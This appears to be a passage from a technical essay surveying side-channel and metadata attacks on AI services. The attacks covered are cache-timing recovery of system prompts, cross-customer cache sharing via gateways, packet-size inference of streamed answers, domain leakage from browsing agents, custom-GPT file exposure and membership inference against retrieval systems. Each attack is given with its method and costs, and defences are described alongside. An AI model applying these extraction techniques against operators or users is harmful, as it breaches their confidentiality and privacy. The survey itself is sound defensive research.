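In principle, an attacker can recover an unknown prompt by guessing its next token, keeping the guess that gets a faster reply, and repeating. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this on servers running open-source software. They could tell a cache hit from a miss on a single token with 99% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.3%. They flushed the cache with batches of unrelated requests so that their own guesses wouldn't spoil the measurements. Recovery took an average of 111.46 queries per token and was 89.0% accurate. At that rate, Larkfield's 1,200-token system prompt would take about 134,000 queries.

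Gu and colleagues couldn't do the same on commercial services. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong guess makes every later guess fail because the cache requires an exact match. They thought Song and colleagues' attack was unlikely to work in practice, partly because it was tested without network delays. They also said it needed over 200 measurements per token, perhaps based on an earlier version of the paper. The 99% figure is therefore good evidence that the attack works on a nearby server under controlled conditions, but weak evidence that it would work on a busy, distant service over the internet.

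In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the gap in response time between cache hits and misses grew with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model. It shrank on faster GPUs and almost vanished under heavy load, when requests spent most of their time waiting in a queue. Gu and colleagues, however, found no clear effect of model size on Fireworks' service, possibly because a commercial provider runs its larger models on more hardware.

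Song and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which store finished answers and return one when a new question means roughly the same as an old one. An attacker needs only a good guess at the subject of the victim's question, not its exact words. In tests on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, they distinguished cached answers from new ones with 81.4% accuracy in one trial and 95.4% after five. If Larkfield used such a cache, a policyholder could ask how to appeal against a fraud finding and learn from a quick answer that another customer had probably asked about it.

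Song and colleagues name Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI as susceptible to cache attacks, while Gu and colleagues found that Claude and DeepSeek don't share caches between unrelated customers. Both can be right, because a provider that keeps each customer's cache separate may still let one user of a customer's application probe another user of the same application.

### Gateways that pool their customers

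OpenRouter, a large gateway, normally sends its customers' requests to providers under its own credentials, so a provider sees them all as one organisation and can't separate them. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested the effect in November and December 2025 with one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. He found sharing between accounts at all three providers when he sent requests through OpenRouter, but none when he sent them directly.

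The evidence was strong for Groq and Fireworks. Groq's token counts showed a 100% hit rate between accounts, and Fireworks' timings differed by far more than chance could explain. For OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests hit the other account's text, well below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for a positive result. But random prompts of 4,096 tokens don't match by accident, so even a few hits mean some sharing took place. The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

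Timing alone would have missed much of this. Fahey's timings for OpenAI never reached statistical significance, even within a single account where cached-token counts confirmed that the cache was working. In the direct test of Groq, cache hits were slower on average than misses. An outsider has little reason to measure response times when a service returns cached-token counts.

Sun and Cai's team tested where a gateway stops distinguishing between its customers. In their basic test, Alice sends a long random text, Bob sends the same text from another account, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends something different. OpenAI's service reported 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 cached tokens for the four requests, so Bob's first request had reused computation cached from Alice's. Alice's repeat confirms that the cache was working, and Bob's last request confirms that the service doesn't report a hit for everything.

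Sun and colleagues ran the test on five open-source gateways. None gave customers separate provider credentials by default, and with a shared credential all five let Bob detect Alice's text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Labels that identified individual customers could also be lost. One gateway kept a separate label for each customer when it connected to one type of model, but not when it connected to another. When one gateway forwarded requests to a second, the second could overwrite a label that the first had set correctly.

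They also retested OpenRouter, using 28 popular models from its summer 2026 rankings. They found at least one leaking route for 12 models, which carried 33.7% of the token volume of all 28. One model showed no leak on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and 4 went untested. The rankings don't show which route each request took, so the 33.7% is not the share of traffic at risk.

Gateways can't easily fix this on their own. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let a customer simply buy more organisations. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces. A gateway with more than 100 customers therefore has to put some of them in the same workspace, where they share a cache.

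On one commercial gateway, the team went beyond yes-or-no answers and recovered eight unknown words in a row. They had planted the words themselves and had only four candidates for each position. The experiment took 258 requests, including controls, and relied on exact cached-token counts. With 2,048 candidates per word, the same method would need 98,370 requests. An attacker could plausibly fill in a blank in a known template this way, but recovering a long, unfamiliar system prompt would be much harder.

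### What it costs to keep customers apart

The surest defence is a separate cache for each customer. A server can do this with a cache salt, a secret value that goes into the label of a prompt's first block. Every later label depends on the first, so the labels for two customers with different salts never match. vLLM added this option after a public vulnerability report in 2025.

The cost of giving each customer a separate cache depends on how much text their requests have in common. Gu and colleagues expected it to be small, since strangers rarely send the same long opening. But coding agents put the same thousands of tokens of instructions and tool definitions before every user's request. Sun and colleagues added the public prompts of such agents to the start of 5,713 chat requests and replayed them. Fully separate caches raised the modelled cost to between 2.29 and 3.14 times that of a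 shared cache. When customers shared only the cache of the public prompt, the increase was 1.7 to 2.5%. These figures use typical prices, so actual bills would differ.

Larkfield could apply the same split to its own users. Its 2,000 tokens of tool definitions and instructions are the same for everyone, so sharing them between policyholders reveals nothing about any individual. The passages and questions that follow differ between policyholders, and one policyholder might probe for another's.

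An operator that can't set a salt can change the prompt instead. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends putting a unique session identifier early in the prompt, which prevents anything after it from matching another session. Putting the identifier at the very start would also prevent reuse of the instructions, so Larkfield would do better to put it right after them. But the model has to read the identifier, which can affect its answers. Sun and colleagues tried two kinds of marker on 100 local tasks, and correct answers fell from 100 to 79 with one and 85 with the other. A small pilot on a commercial model showed no such drop.

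Pennas and colleagues designed CacheSolidarity to preserve more of the cache sharing between customers. It is probably the system that Sun and colleagues cite as PrefixWall. CacheSolidarity records which customer created each cached block. When a second customer reuses a block, the system flags the block, and from then on other customers can't reuse whatever the owner wrote after it. Someone who tries one name after another in a known template would therefore soon stop getting cache hits.

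Compared with separate caches, CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more reuse and up to 30% lower delay. On average, its performance was within 5 to 10% of a fully shared cache. It doesn't protect a secret in the first block, or one that the attacker guesses correctly before anyone has triggered the flag. These gaps left 3 to 4% of real prompts unprotected in the researchers' tests, and they recommend full isolation where that is too many.

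### Why it isn't enough to slow down the hits

A provider could instead keep one shared cache and delay every hit until it looks like a miss. Customers would lose the speed, but as Gu and colleagues point out, the provider would still save computing time. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes another defence, notes that to hide the difference completely, the provider would have to make hits as slow as the slowest misses.

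Sun and Xiao found that delaying a response to hide a cache hit still leaks information. Common inference servers never sit idle while requests are waiting, so when a hit saves 68 ms of work, every request behind it moves up by 68 ms, even if the response itself is delayed. An attacker can detect this by putting small requests of their own in the queue and timing when they finish.

On a single vLLM server running at up to half its capacity, an attacker could tell in one attempt whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. The attack's advantage was at least 0.98, meaning it was at least 98 percentage points more likely to answer "cached" when the text was there than when it wasn't. Using only one attempt avoids the problem of the attacker's own request going into the cache. The flags in CacheSolidarity also leaked, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

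The attack needs a short gap in other people's traffic. Sun and Xiao estimate that if their server received more than about 10 other requests per second, those requests would interrupt the measurement more than a fifth of the time. Another obstacle is that large providers spread requests over many machines. The researchers replayed real traffic patterns on servers they controlled, so their test doesn't show that the attack could read a stranger's prompt on a commercial service.

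Random delays didn't help much. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to add between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to each response on average. They also prove that any benefit a customer can notice from other people's cached text reveals something about that text, so a provider that wants no leakage has to keep the savings for itself. They recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another. For an application like Larkfield's, only the operator knows who those users are, so it would have to tell the provider.

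### What encryption leaves visible

Someone watching the network, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, sees only encrypted packets. These are informative because chat services usually stream their answers piece by piece.

TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses, hides a message's content but not its length. With the ciphers most sites use, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. Suppose Larkfield's assistant sends one token per packet, with 200 bytes of overhead in each, and the observer records packets of 205, 207, 203 and 208 bytes. The tokens must be 5, 7, 3 and 8 characters long, counting the spaces in front of them. Both "Storm damage is covered" and "Water damage is limited" fit those lengths.

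In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into likely sentences. They gave it earlier sentences as context and tuned it to the style of the assistant they were attacking. It accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. The attack worked on traffic from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot.

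The attack depends on recovering the length of each token, so a service can weaken it by sending several tokens together. In the example, a single packet containing all four tokens would reveal only their total length, 23 characters.

### Recognising a topic

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, rather than recover its words. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 language models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and the time between packets, and tested them on phrasings not used in training.

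The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 100%, and they give 50% as the score for random guessing. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98%, and packet sizes alone were usually enough. Google's Gemini models scored between 81.9% and 84.0% and Amazon's Nova models between 71.2% and 77.5%, possibly because those services send more tokens per packet.

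Conversations about money laundering, the target topic, were almost as common as unrelated ones in the experiment, but they would be rare on a real network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a mix with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target conversation. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms.

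That projection needs some caution because a test on at most 11,716 unrelated questions can't establish that false alarms never happen. Even with none in the whole set, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900 (the 95% upper confidence limit). In a million conversations with this mix, that would mean some 250 false alarms, while the observer would find 5 to 20 of the roughly 100 conversations about money laundering. The high AUPRC scores are solid evidence that the packets carry information about the topic, but it is much less certain that an observer could pick out a handful of people from a whole country's traffic. The study also tested only one topic, and answers about money laundering may be unusually alike.

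Neither study recovered a hidden prompt. The packets reveal the user's subject and sometimes the wording of the answer, but they mostly show only how the system itself delivers its text. The café owner therefore poses little threat to an operator's instructions, but may pose a serious threat to its customers' privacy.

### Padding and its limits

A service can hide token lengths by padding each packet with filler. If Larkfield padded every token to 32 bytes, the four packets in the example would all be the same size. An answer of 300 tokens with an average length of 5 characters would grow from 1,500 bytes to 9,600, which is still far smaller than a typical photograph. But the observer could still count and time the packets.

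McDonald and Bar Or explain that some servers use shortcuts that produce predictable tokens faster than surprising ones, so the timing of an answer's tokens depends on its content. A service could stop streaming and send each answer whole, but the total time would still partly reveal the answer's length. In work they cite, the total time was enough to suggest which language a system was translating into, because some languages need more tokens than others.

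The researchers tested random padding, sending tokens in batches, and injecting extra packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Some providers added initial countermeasures after the researchers contacted them, so the published scores may overstate the risk on those services today.

### Agents that browse the web

Some people run a language model on their own computer so that no provider sees their prompts. This works as long as the model stays offline, but a research agent searches the web and reads pages from many sites before it writes a report. The user's internet provider can usually see the domain names of those sites, even when it can't see the pages.

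Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that local research agents visit 70 to 140 domains per request, in quick bursts that look nothing like a person browsing. An observer who sees an agent contact several clinics, a support forum and a medical reference site within a minute can roughly infer what its user asked. The researchers ran agents on search queries from real and simulated users, recorded the domains visited, and used these examples to teach a language model to infer prompts from domains.

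By the paper's own measure of similarity, the attack recovered over 73% of what the prompts asked for and the subject knowledge in them, though this figure is not the share of words recovered. Over several sessions, it also inferred up to 19 traits from a list of 32 personal traits that included gender and political views. It remained effective when the observer could see only 60% of the domains. The attack assumes that the user has no VPN and that website names travel unencrypted, so a careful user could block much of it.

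Padding the packets wouldn't help here, because an observer can infer the subject from the domain names alone. Jeong and colleagues instead had the agent make decoy searches or rely on fewer, more general sites. These measures made the attack 29% less effective on average and hardly affected the quality of the reports. The domains also show where an agent gets its material, so the company selling the agent may want to hide them too.

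## What does metadata reveal about the documents a system retrieves?

The domains that a research agent contacts roughly indicate what it read. A system that searches its own knowledge base can reveal much more, because the search produces queries, file names, scores and passages, some of which may reach the user's browser along with the answer. An outsider who sees none of this data can still test whether the knowledge base contains a particular document, but the test takes many questions, and a positive result is weaker evidence than it seems.

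### Files behind OpenAI's custom GPTs

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users customise. A builder writes a system prompt, chooses tools and can upload up to 20 files, such as textbooks, for the GPT to consult. Shen and colleagues investigated how much an ordinary account holder could learn about those files.

They used store metadata for 651,022 GPTs, which a crawler had collected on 17 July 2024 by searching the GPT Store for each of the 10,000 most common English words. They also opened conversations with 1,466 GPTs and recorded the answers, along with 11,820 messages that passed between the browser and OpenAI's server. Talking to every GPT would have taken four to six years under the limits on their four accounts.

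In another case of excessive data exposure, the store's replies included the identifiers, types and number of each GPT's files, although the store page needed none of this information. Shen and colleagues could see from these replies that 154,870 of the GPTs (23.79%) had files, with an average of four each, and that PDFs were by far the most common type. Someone could learn, for example, that a rival's GPT relied on six PDFs and a spreadsheet without opening a conversation with it.

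Each conversation began with an initialisation message that configured the GPT and also reached the user's browser. The message included the title and size of every file. Some titles also revealed what builders had asked OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, to make. DALL·E put the user's prompt in each picture's file name by default, and many builders had uploaded pictures made with it.

After the initialisation message, many GPTs called a built-in search tool several times. Each call produced a message with the identifier, title and full content of one file. These messages exposed the content of 55.3% of the files in the tested GPTs. The researchers had selected the 1,000 most used GPTs and only 500 at random, and some of these were inaccessible, so the percentage isn't an estimate for the whole store.

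Builders had instructed six of the GPTs not to disclose their files, and these GPTs refused when the researchers asked for them. The search tool's messages could still expose the files' content.

### How the researchers worked out which files went out

The 55.3% included some file types more often than others. Word documents (`docx`) appeared in the search messages 88.89% of the time and PDFs 51.47% of the time, while images and videos never appeared. Shen and colleagues looked for a rule behind the selection by combining two layers of metadata. The initialisation message gave the size of every file, and the search messages showed which files had gone out in full.

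The researchers took a random sample of GPTs and sorted each one's files from smallest to largest. The exposed files were always the smallest, and content stopped appearing once the running total of file sizes passed about 100,000 tokens. For example, if a GPT had files of 5,000, 20,000, 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, the running totals would be 5,000, 25,000, 85,000 and 175,000, so the first three files would be exposed and the fourth would not.

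OpenAI hadn't published this rule, and the researchers inferred it from patterns in the output. It fits their sample well, but size alone may not explain which files appeared. Only 22 of 255 Markdown files did, even though Markdown files are usually small.

The rule also means that the 55.3% of files made up a much smaller share of the text. Files in the tested GPTs averaged 117,686 tokens, so four would total about 470,000 tokens, and 100,000 is roughly a fifth of that.

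What the user typed seems to have had little effect on which files were sent. The researchers got the same messages whether they asked for a list of files or sent a single space. But neither input was a real question about a subject, so the comparison can't show what the tool would have fetched later in an ordinary conversation.

### Reading the messages compared with asking the GPT

Earlier studies had asked GPTs for their files and counted any file name in the answer as a leak. A model can invent a file name, so nobody knew how many of those leaks were real. Shen and colleagues had a reliable list of each GPT's files to check against, because the identifiers and titles in the initialisation messages matched those in the search messages.

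They compared the titles in the GPTs' answers with that list. The answers were 84.2% accurate for GPTs with the code tool switched on and 65.4% for GPTs without it. Some GPTs named only some of their files, and others made up files. The code tool probably helped because it lets the model look at the folder. An outsider who can read the messages has no reason to ask the model for titles.

A flaw in the sandbox where the code tool ran also let ordinary users download original files from 95.95% of the tested GPTs that had the tool switched on. Of 566 PDFs the researchers examined, 163 carried explicit copyright notices forbidding reproduction. These included books from major publishers and internal documents from a listed company.

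OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report. All these percentages describe the service when the researchers collected the data, which was July 2024 for the store.

The researchers also built test bots on two other platforms, Poe and FlowGPT, using four of their own files. On Poe, a user who asked about the files could open a sources window showing titles and content. On FlowGPT, the researchers found no leak in the metadata, messages or answers. A platform can therefore offer file uploads without sending file details to every visitor, although testing a few bots doesn't rule out leaks elsewhere on FlowGPT.

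### What search tools return to the developer

Developers who build on a provider's API can now turn on a search tool that the provider runs. The reply then contains the answer and a record of the search. In the example in OpenAI's guide to searching files, the record includes the query, and the answer comes with the identifier and name of each cited file. The search results field is empty. OpenAI's *File search*, another version of the guide, explains that developers have to request the results.

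A developer who requests the search results gets considerably more information about the documents. According to *Class ResponseFileSearchToolCall.Result*, part of the documentation for a Java library, each result can have a relevance score between 0 and 1 and up to 16 labels that the developer attached to the file, such as a department name or an expiry date. Other providers return more by default. Aleph Alpha's *File Search*, for example, describes a reply that includes each search and its results.

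For web searches, OpenAI distinguishes between citations, which are the most relevant pages, and sources, which are all the URLs the model consulted. The source list is often longer. Google's replies link sources to individual sentences. In Google's example about the 2024 European football championship, the first sentence of the answer is linked to Al Jazeera's site and the second to both Al Jazeera's and UEFA's.

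| Service | Queries | Sources | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, files | Returned | Names and identifiers of cited files | Scores and passages on request |
| OpenAI, web | Usually returned | Cited addresses | All consulted addresses on request |
| Google | Returned | Supporting references | Which sentence rests on which source |
| Aleph Alpha | Returned | Source of each citation | Search results included |

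As with token counts, a user sees these fields only if the operator's server forwards them. Gateways can forward them too. For example, OpenRouter's *OutputWebSearchServerToolItemAction* lists the model's query and, optionally, the addresses the search returned.

Suppose Larkfield's server forwards everything. A policyholder asks whether her policy covers her fence, and the reply lists two queries, "storm damage fence exclusions" and "fence claims fraud indicators". She didn't mention fraud, so the second query suggests that Larkfield's instructions or its search software look for signs of fraud in ordinary questions. The query may therefore reveal something about the hidden prompt as well as the knowledge base, but she can't tell whether the instructions or the software produced it. According to OpenAI's description of an older version of its file search, the tool itself rewrites queries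 and splits complex ones into several searches, so an unexpected query may come from the provider's software.

She would learn more from the file names. A name such as "referral triggers, draft 7" shows that a document exists, what it is for and that people have revised it. If the same name appeared a month later with a different identifier, Larkfield had probably uploaded a new copy.

Relevance scores are harder to interpret. They are useful mainly for comparing documents within one search, or the same search on two days. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the document answers the question. The older OpenAI tool had a default minimum score of zero and could pass up to 20 passages to the model, so even a question outside the knowledge base could return a full set of poor matches. An application that forwarded all its results would list documents that had nothing to do with the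 answer.

Token counts and citations can show whether a search found anything, even when the results are left out. In *Evals API*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the results field in a testing tool was always empty. The developer could still tell which searches had succeeded, because their prompts had more than 10,000 tokens and the answers had citations, compared with about 3,000 tokens and no citations when retrieval failed. If the tool used passages of 800 tokens, the older version's default, the extra 7,000 tokens would be about nine passages. A user who receives only a token count can make the same calculation.

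### ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console

The owners of the websites that a system searches may also see some of its users' prompts. Google Search Console shows website owners which Google searches their pages appeared in. In November 2025, news outlets reported that two consultants, Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić, had found entries in it that looked like private ChatGPT prompts.

According to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, Packer counted about 200 of these prompts, some very personal. Most entries in Search Console are a few words long, but these were short texts, and each began with the address of a ChatGPT page. The consultants traced them to a faulty input box on ChatGPT's site, which apparently caused a web search for every prompt and put the page's address in front of the user's words.

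That address also explains why the prompts reached unrelated websites. TechSpot reports that Google split it into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", so the searches appeared in the records of sites that ranked well for those words. Owners of such sites, including Packer, received the prompts without doing anything to obtain them.

OpenAI told the news site Ars Technica that it had fixed an error affecting a small number of searches, but it didn't confirm the consultants' explanation. Packer concluded that the software that normally reduces a prompt to a few search terms had sent the whole prompt instead. He thought the entries were very probably ChatGPT prompts but didn't claim to be certain.

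The address at the start of every entry is strong evidence that the prompts came from ChatGPT. The consultants reasoned that queries sent over a private connection wouldn't appear in Search Console, so the entries also suggest that ChatGPT was getting results from Google's ordinary search. This fits Palazzolo's separate report in *Meet the Google-Scraping Startup Used by ChatGPT, Cursor and Perplexity* that OpenAI was a customer of SerpApi, which copies Google's search results and sells access to them. The entries alone couldn't show that the queries went through SerpApi, and 200 entries on one consultant's site are little basis for estimating how many prompts leaked in total.

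Some search companies now give website owners this kind of information deliberately. Practical Ecommerce's *Filter AI Mode Prompts in Search Console* reports that Microsoft's Bing shows site owners "grounding queries", the searches behind AI answers. Google's AI Mode, a chat version of its search engine, records users' prompts as search queries, including follow-ups as short as "yes". Site owners can use this data to learn what people ask and when an AI system looks for their pages, but they can't choose the questions.

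### Testing whether a knowledge base contains a document

Membership inference means finding out whether a given item belongs to a hidden collection. A publisher might want to know whether its textbook has been loaded into a company's assistant, or a former Larkfield employee might wonder whether the fraud guide she wrote is still in use. Researchers first developed membership inference for training data. It works differently for retrieval because the system fetches the actual document while it answers.

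A citation is the best evidence that a system has access to a document. If the former employee asks about a detail in her guide and its title appears in the source list, the system has access to the guide, provided that no other document has the same title. A missing citation is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the search may have missed the guide or the operator may hide some sources.

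Relevance scores can also help. If she submits a paragraph from the guide as her question, a stored copy should score unusually high. But the system may rewrite her text before searching, and a similar document could score almost as well. She would need to know how high results normally score when the submitted paragraph comes from a document outside the collection.

She could also watch for changes in the assistant's answers. If it starts giving a new claims deadline the day after Larkfield revises its manual, the knowledge base probably now includes the revised manual, though a developer might equally have put the new deadline in the system prompt.

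Most chat pages return no scores and only selected citations. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a test for whether a system's collection contains a given document that uses only the text of the answers, so removing metadata doesn't stop it. The attacker, who must already have the document, gets a language model to write a short summary of it and 30 yes-or-no questions that would be hard to answer without it. A second model reads the document and records the right answers. The attacker then asks the target system each question, putting the summary first so that the search finds the document if it is there.

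The attacker's score rises with each right answer and falls when the system replies that it doesn't know:

*S* = (right answers − *λ* × "don't know" answers) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of questions and *λ* is the penalty for each "I don't know" answer. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and the attacker asks 30 questions. If the document is in the collection, the system might get 25 right and answer "I don't know" to one, for a score of (25 − 0.5)/30, or 0.82. If the document isn't there, the system might get 14 right through guesswork and general knowledge and answer "I don't know" to eight, for a score of (14 − 4)/30, or 0.33. The attacker sets a threshold by running the test on similar documents known to be absent.

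Naseh and colleagues tried this on three collections of scientific and medical documents. For each collection, they tested 1,000 documents that were in it and 1,000 that weren't. Their systems rewrote each question before searching, retrieved three documents and used one of four open-weight language models to answer. They compared the results with those of two membership tests from 2024. One gives the system the first half of the document and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. The other gives the system the document with some words hidden, for it to fill in.

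| Test | Documents detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 30 questions, Naseh and colleagues | 26–91% |
| Fill in hidden words (2024) | 14–80% |
| First half of the document (2024) | 2–28% |

The ranges cover all 12 combinations of collection and model. With Llama 3.1, filling in hidden words detected more documents than the questions did in two of the three collections. A third test from 2024 involves asking the system whether it has the text. Guessing would be right half the time, and this test was right 53 to 54% of the time with Google's small Gemma 2 model and 73 to 81% with Llama.

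The older membership tests are also easier to detect. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o sort questions into natural ones and attempts to probe the system's documents. It flagged between 63% and 100% of the older tests' questions but only 1.2% of the questions from their own test. A commercial filter flagged 5% of their questions, compared with 12.6% of ordinary questions to a medical chatbot. An operator who made that filter strict enough to catch the attack would also block many patients' questions.

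Preparing the questions cost less than two cents per document at January 2025 prices. The method needs a document long and distinctive enough for 30 questions, so it wouldn't work on a three-line notice.

In the same experiments, 93 to 99% of the questions about a stored document still retrieved it after rewriting. If the system had listed the title of every document it retrieved, an attacker would usually have needed only one or two questions to confirm that the document was stored.

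### When a positive result is probably wrong

The false alarms occurred mainly when the collection lacked the document but contained a similar one with the same answers, or when the language model could answer from its training alone. Naseh and colleagues had removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from their collections, which made the test easier than it would be in a company that keeps several versions of each manual.

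The share of positives that are false also depends on how likely the documents were to be there before testing. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 titles, of which 100 are actually in a company's knowledge base. The test detects 80% of the documents that are there and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that aren't. The publisher gets 80 correct positives from the 100 and 495 false ones from the other 9,900, so only about 14% of the 575 positives are correct.

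The same calculation in terms of probability is:

P(present | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

For a publisher searching thousands of titles, reducing false alarms matters more than finding every copy. Naseh and colleagues' best result at a 5% false alarm rate was 99.8% detection, but a positive would still be correct only about 17% of the time. Their worst result at a 1% false alarm rate was 26% detection, and a positive would be correct about 21% of the time.

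The former employee is in a much better position. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that Larkfield still uses her guide, a positive result from the test with an 80% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate raises that to 94%. But she would have trouble setting the threshold, because she would need similar fraud guides that Larkfield doesn't have.

Repeating the test doesn't remove all the errors. If Larkfield has replaced her guide with a lightly edited version, new questions about the old guide will mostly get the same right answers. She should instead ask about details she knows changed between versions. An attacker can also ask a general model with no knowledge base the same questions and discard any it answers correctly, which removes some of the false alarms caused by the model's training.

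### What it costs to hide the documents

An operator's server can remove queries, relevance scores and internal identifiers from replies without making the answers worse. Removing sources would hurt users, who rely on them to check answers. It may also not be allowed for web searches, because OpenAI requires applications that display web results to show citations as prominent, clickable links.

For private files, an operator can show a public label in place of the file name. Larkfield's policyholders need to know that an answer comes from section 4 of their policy wording, but they don't need its internal title or version number. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT builders replace file names with random strings. This hides what a file is about, but users can't understand the citation unless the application translates the string back.

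They also propose using the size rule to protect files. A builder could upload files of random text totalling about 100,000 tokens, which would use up the allowance before the real files came up. Under that rule, the decoys would have to be smaller than the files they protect. Ten decoys of 10,000 tokens each would take up half of the 20 places, and a real file of 8,000 tokens would still go out first.

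Telling the model to keep its files secret is easy but unreliable. Shen and colleagues built 12 test GPTs with different combinations of instructions and tried to obtain the files through the sandbox flaw. Six leaked every file, five leaked none and one leaked a quarter of them. A warning that worked with one system prompt could fail completely with another.

Membership tests based on answers are much harder to prevent. They work because the system answers better when it has the document. Naseh and colleagues point out that an operator could hide the difference by making the system answer wrongly about documents it has, which would defeat the system's purpose. The operator could also use a model that knows the answers without the documents, but then the knowledge base would be unnecessary. Retrieving more documents for each question made the test less accurate, possibly because the model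 struggled with the longer prompt, and in that case real users would get worse answers too. They would also wait longer, and the operator would pay for more tokens.

Larkfield can avoid most of this trade-off for its most sensitive document, the fraud guide. Policyholders don't need answers from it, so the company could keep it in a separate knowledge base that only investigators can search. The customer assistant would then be unable to retrieve the guide when asked about it, and would lose no information it should give customers.

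## What reveals the model and the data a system was built from?

An operator may want to hide a system's origins as well as its documents. Many AI products run on a model that another company trained, and predictive systems such as Larkfield's fraud score depend on data from many sources. Model names, tokenizers, error messages and feature names can reveal these origins. The evidence is good for language models, because companies have confirmed some of what outsiders found, but much weaker for predictive systems.

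### The model name in Cursor's traffic

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, made by the company Anysphere. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a programming model that it presented as its own work. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a local proxy, a program that displays messages as it passes them on. Within hours of the launch, Fynn had found this model name:

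`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Cursor's announcement hadn't mentioned Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, the name appeared in an outbound request, so deleting model names from replies wouldn't have hidden it. The model named in a request can differ from the one the host reports having run in its reply if a gateway has switched models.

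Some parts of the name are much easier to interpret than others:

| Part | Likely meaning | Support |
|---|---|---|
| `accounts/anysphere/models` | A model in Anysphere's account with a hosting company | Moonshot named the host as Fireworks |
| `kimi-k2p5` | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the decimal point | Cursor and Moonshot confirmed it |
| `rl` | Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well | Moonshot mentioned it |
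| `0317` | 17 March | Only the format and the launch date |
| `s515` | Perhaps a training step | None |
| `fast` | The faster of two versions on sale | Cursor's price list |

Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", which was right about the base model but left out much of the later training. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor. VentureBeat reads this as a share of all the computing, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reads it as a share of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Moonshot also said that Cursor had continued the pretraining, which isn't indicated in the name. Developers choose these names for their colleagues, so they may leave out what those colleagues already know.

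The name was strong evidence of a connection to Kimi even before anyone confirmed it, since Cursor had no obvious reason to invent one. The name alone couldn't rule out a weaker connection, such as a model trained on Kimi's answers. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then admitted that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start. The Decoder credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model, not to Fynn, though both could have found it independently.

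The name didn't show whether Cursor had permission to use the model. Kimi K2.5's licence allows commercial use but requires large products to display the model's name, and VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met the attribution terms at first. But in a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it used the model through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so the missing credit doesn't prove a breach.

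Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Fynn's post was already spreading by then and eventually reached 2.6 million views.

An outsider who can't find a model's name can ask the model what it is, but the answer is often wrong because training data contains so much text about other models. People who scan the internet for open AI servers seem to prefer metadata. Zenity Labs recorded about 31,000 attempts to read servers' lists of available models, compared with 446 prompts asking a model to identify itself. Some scanners ask an indirect question instead. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), a researcher at the security company GreyNoise said that asking how many states the US has can help tell one model from another.

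### ChatGPT's silent switching

A model name can also show that an operator has changed models without announcing it. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o reported that a different model was answering some of their messages, especially emotional ones. The page still displayed GPT-4o, but users who inspected the data behind it found other names, including `gpt-5-chat-safety`.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. OpenAI had announced plans earlier that month to route some sensitive conversations to other models, but users learned from the metadata that the switching had begun and which messages it affected.

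Turley confirmed the switching, but his confirmation doesn't explain the internal names. `gpt-5-chat-safety` could be a separately trained model or an existing one with a different system prompt. The screenshots came from users who went looking for switched messages, so we can't tell from them how common such messages were.

### Lineage in configuration files

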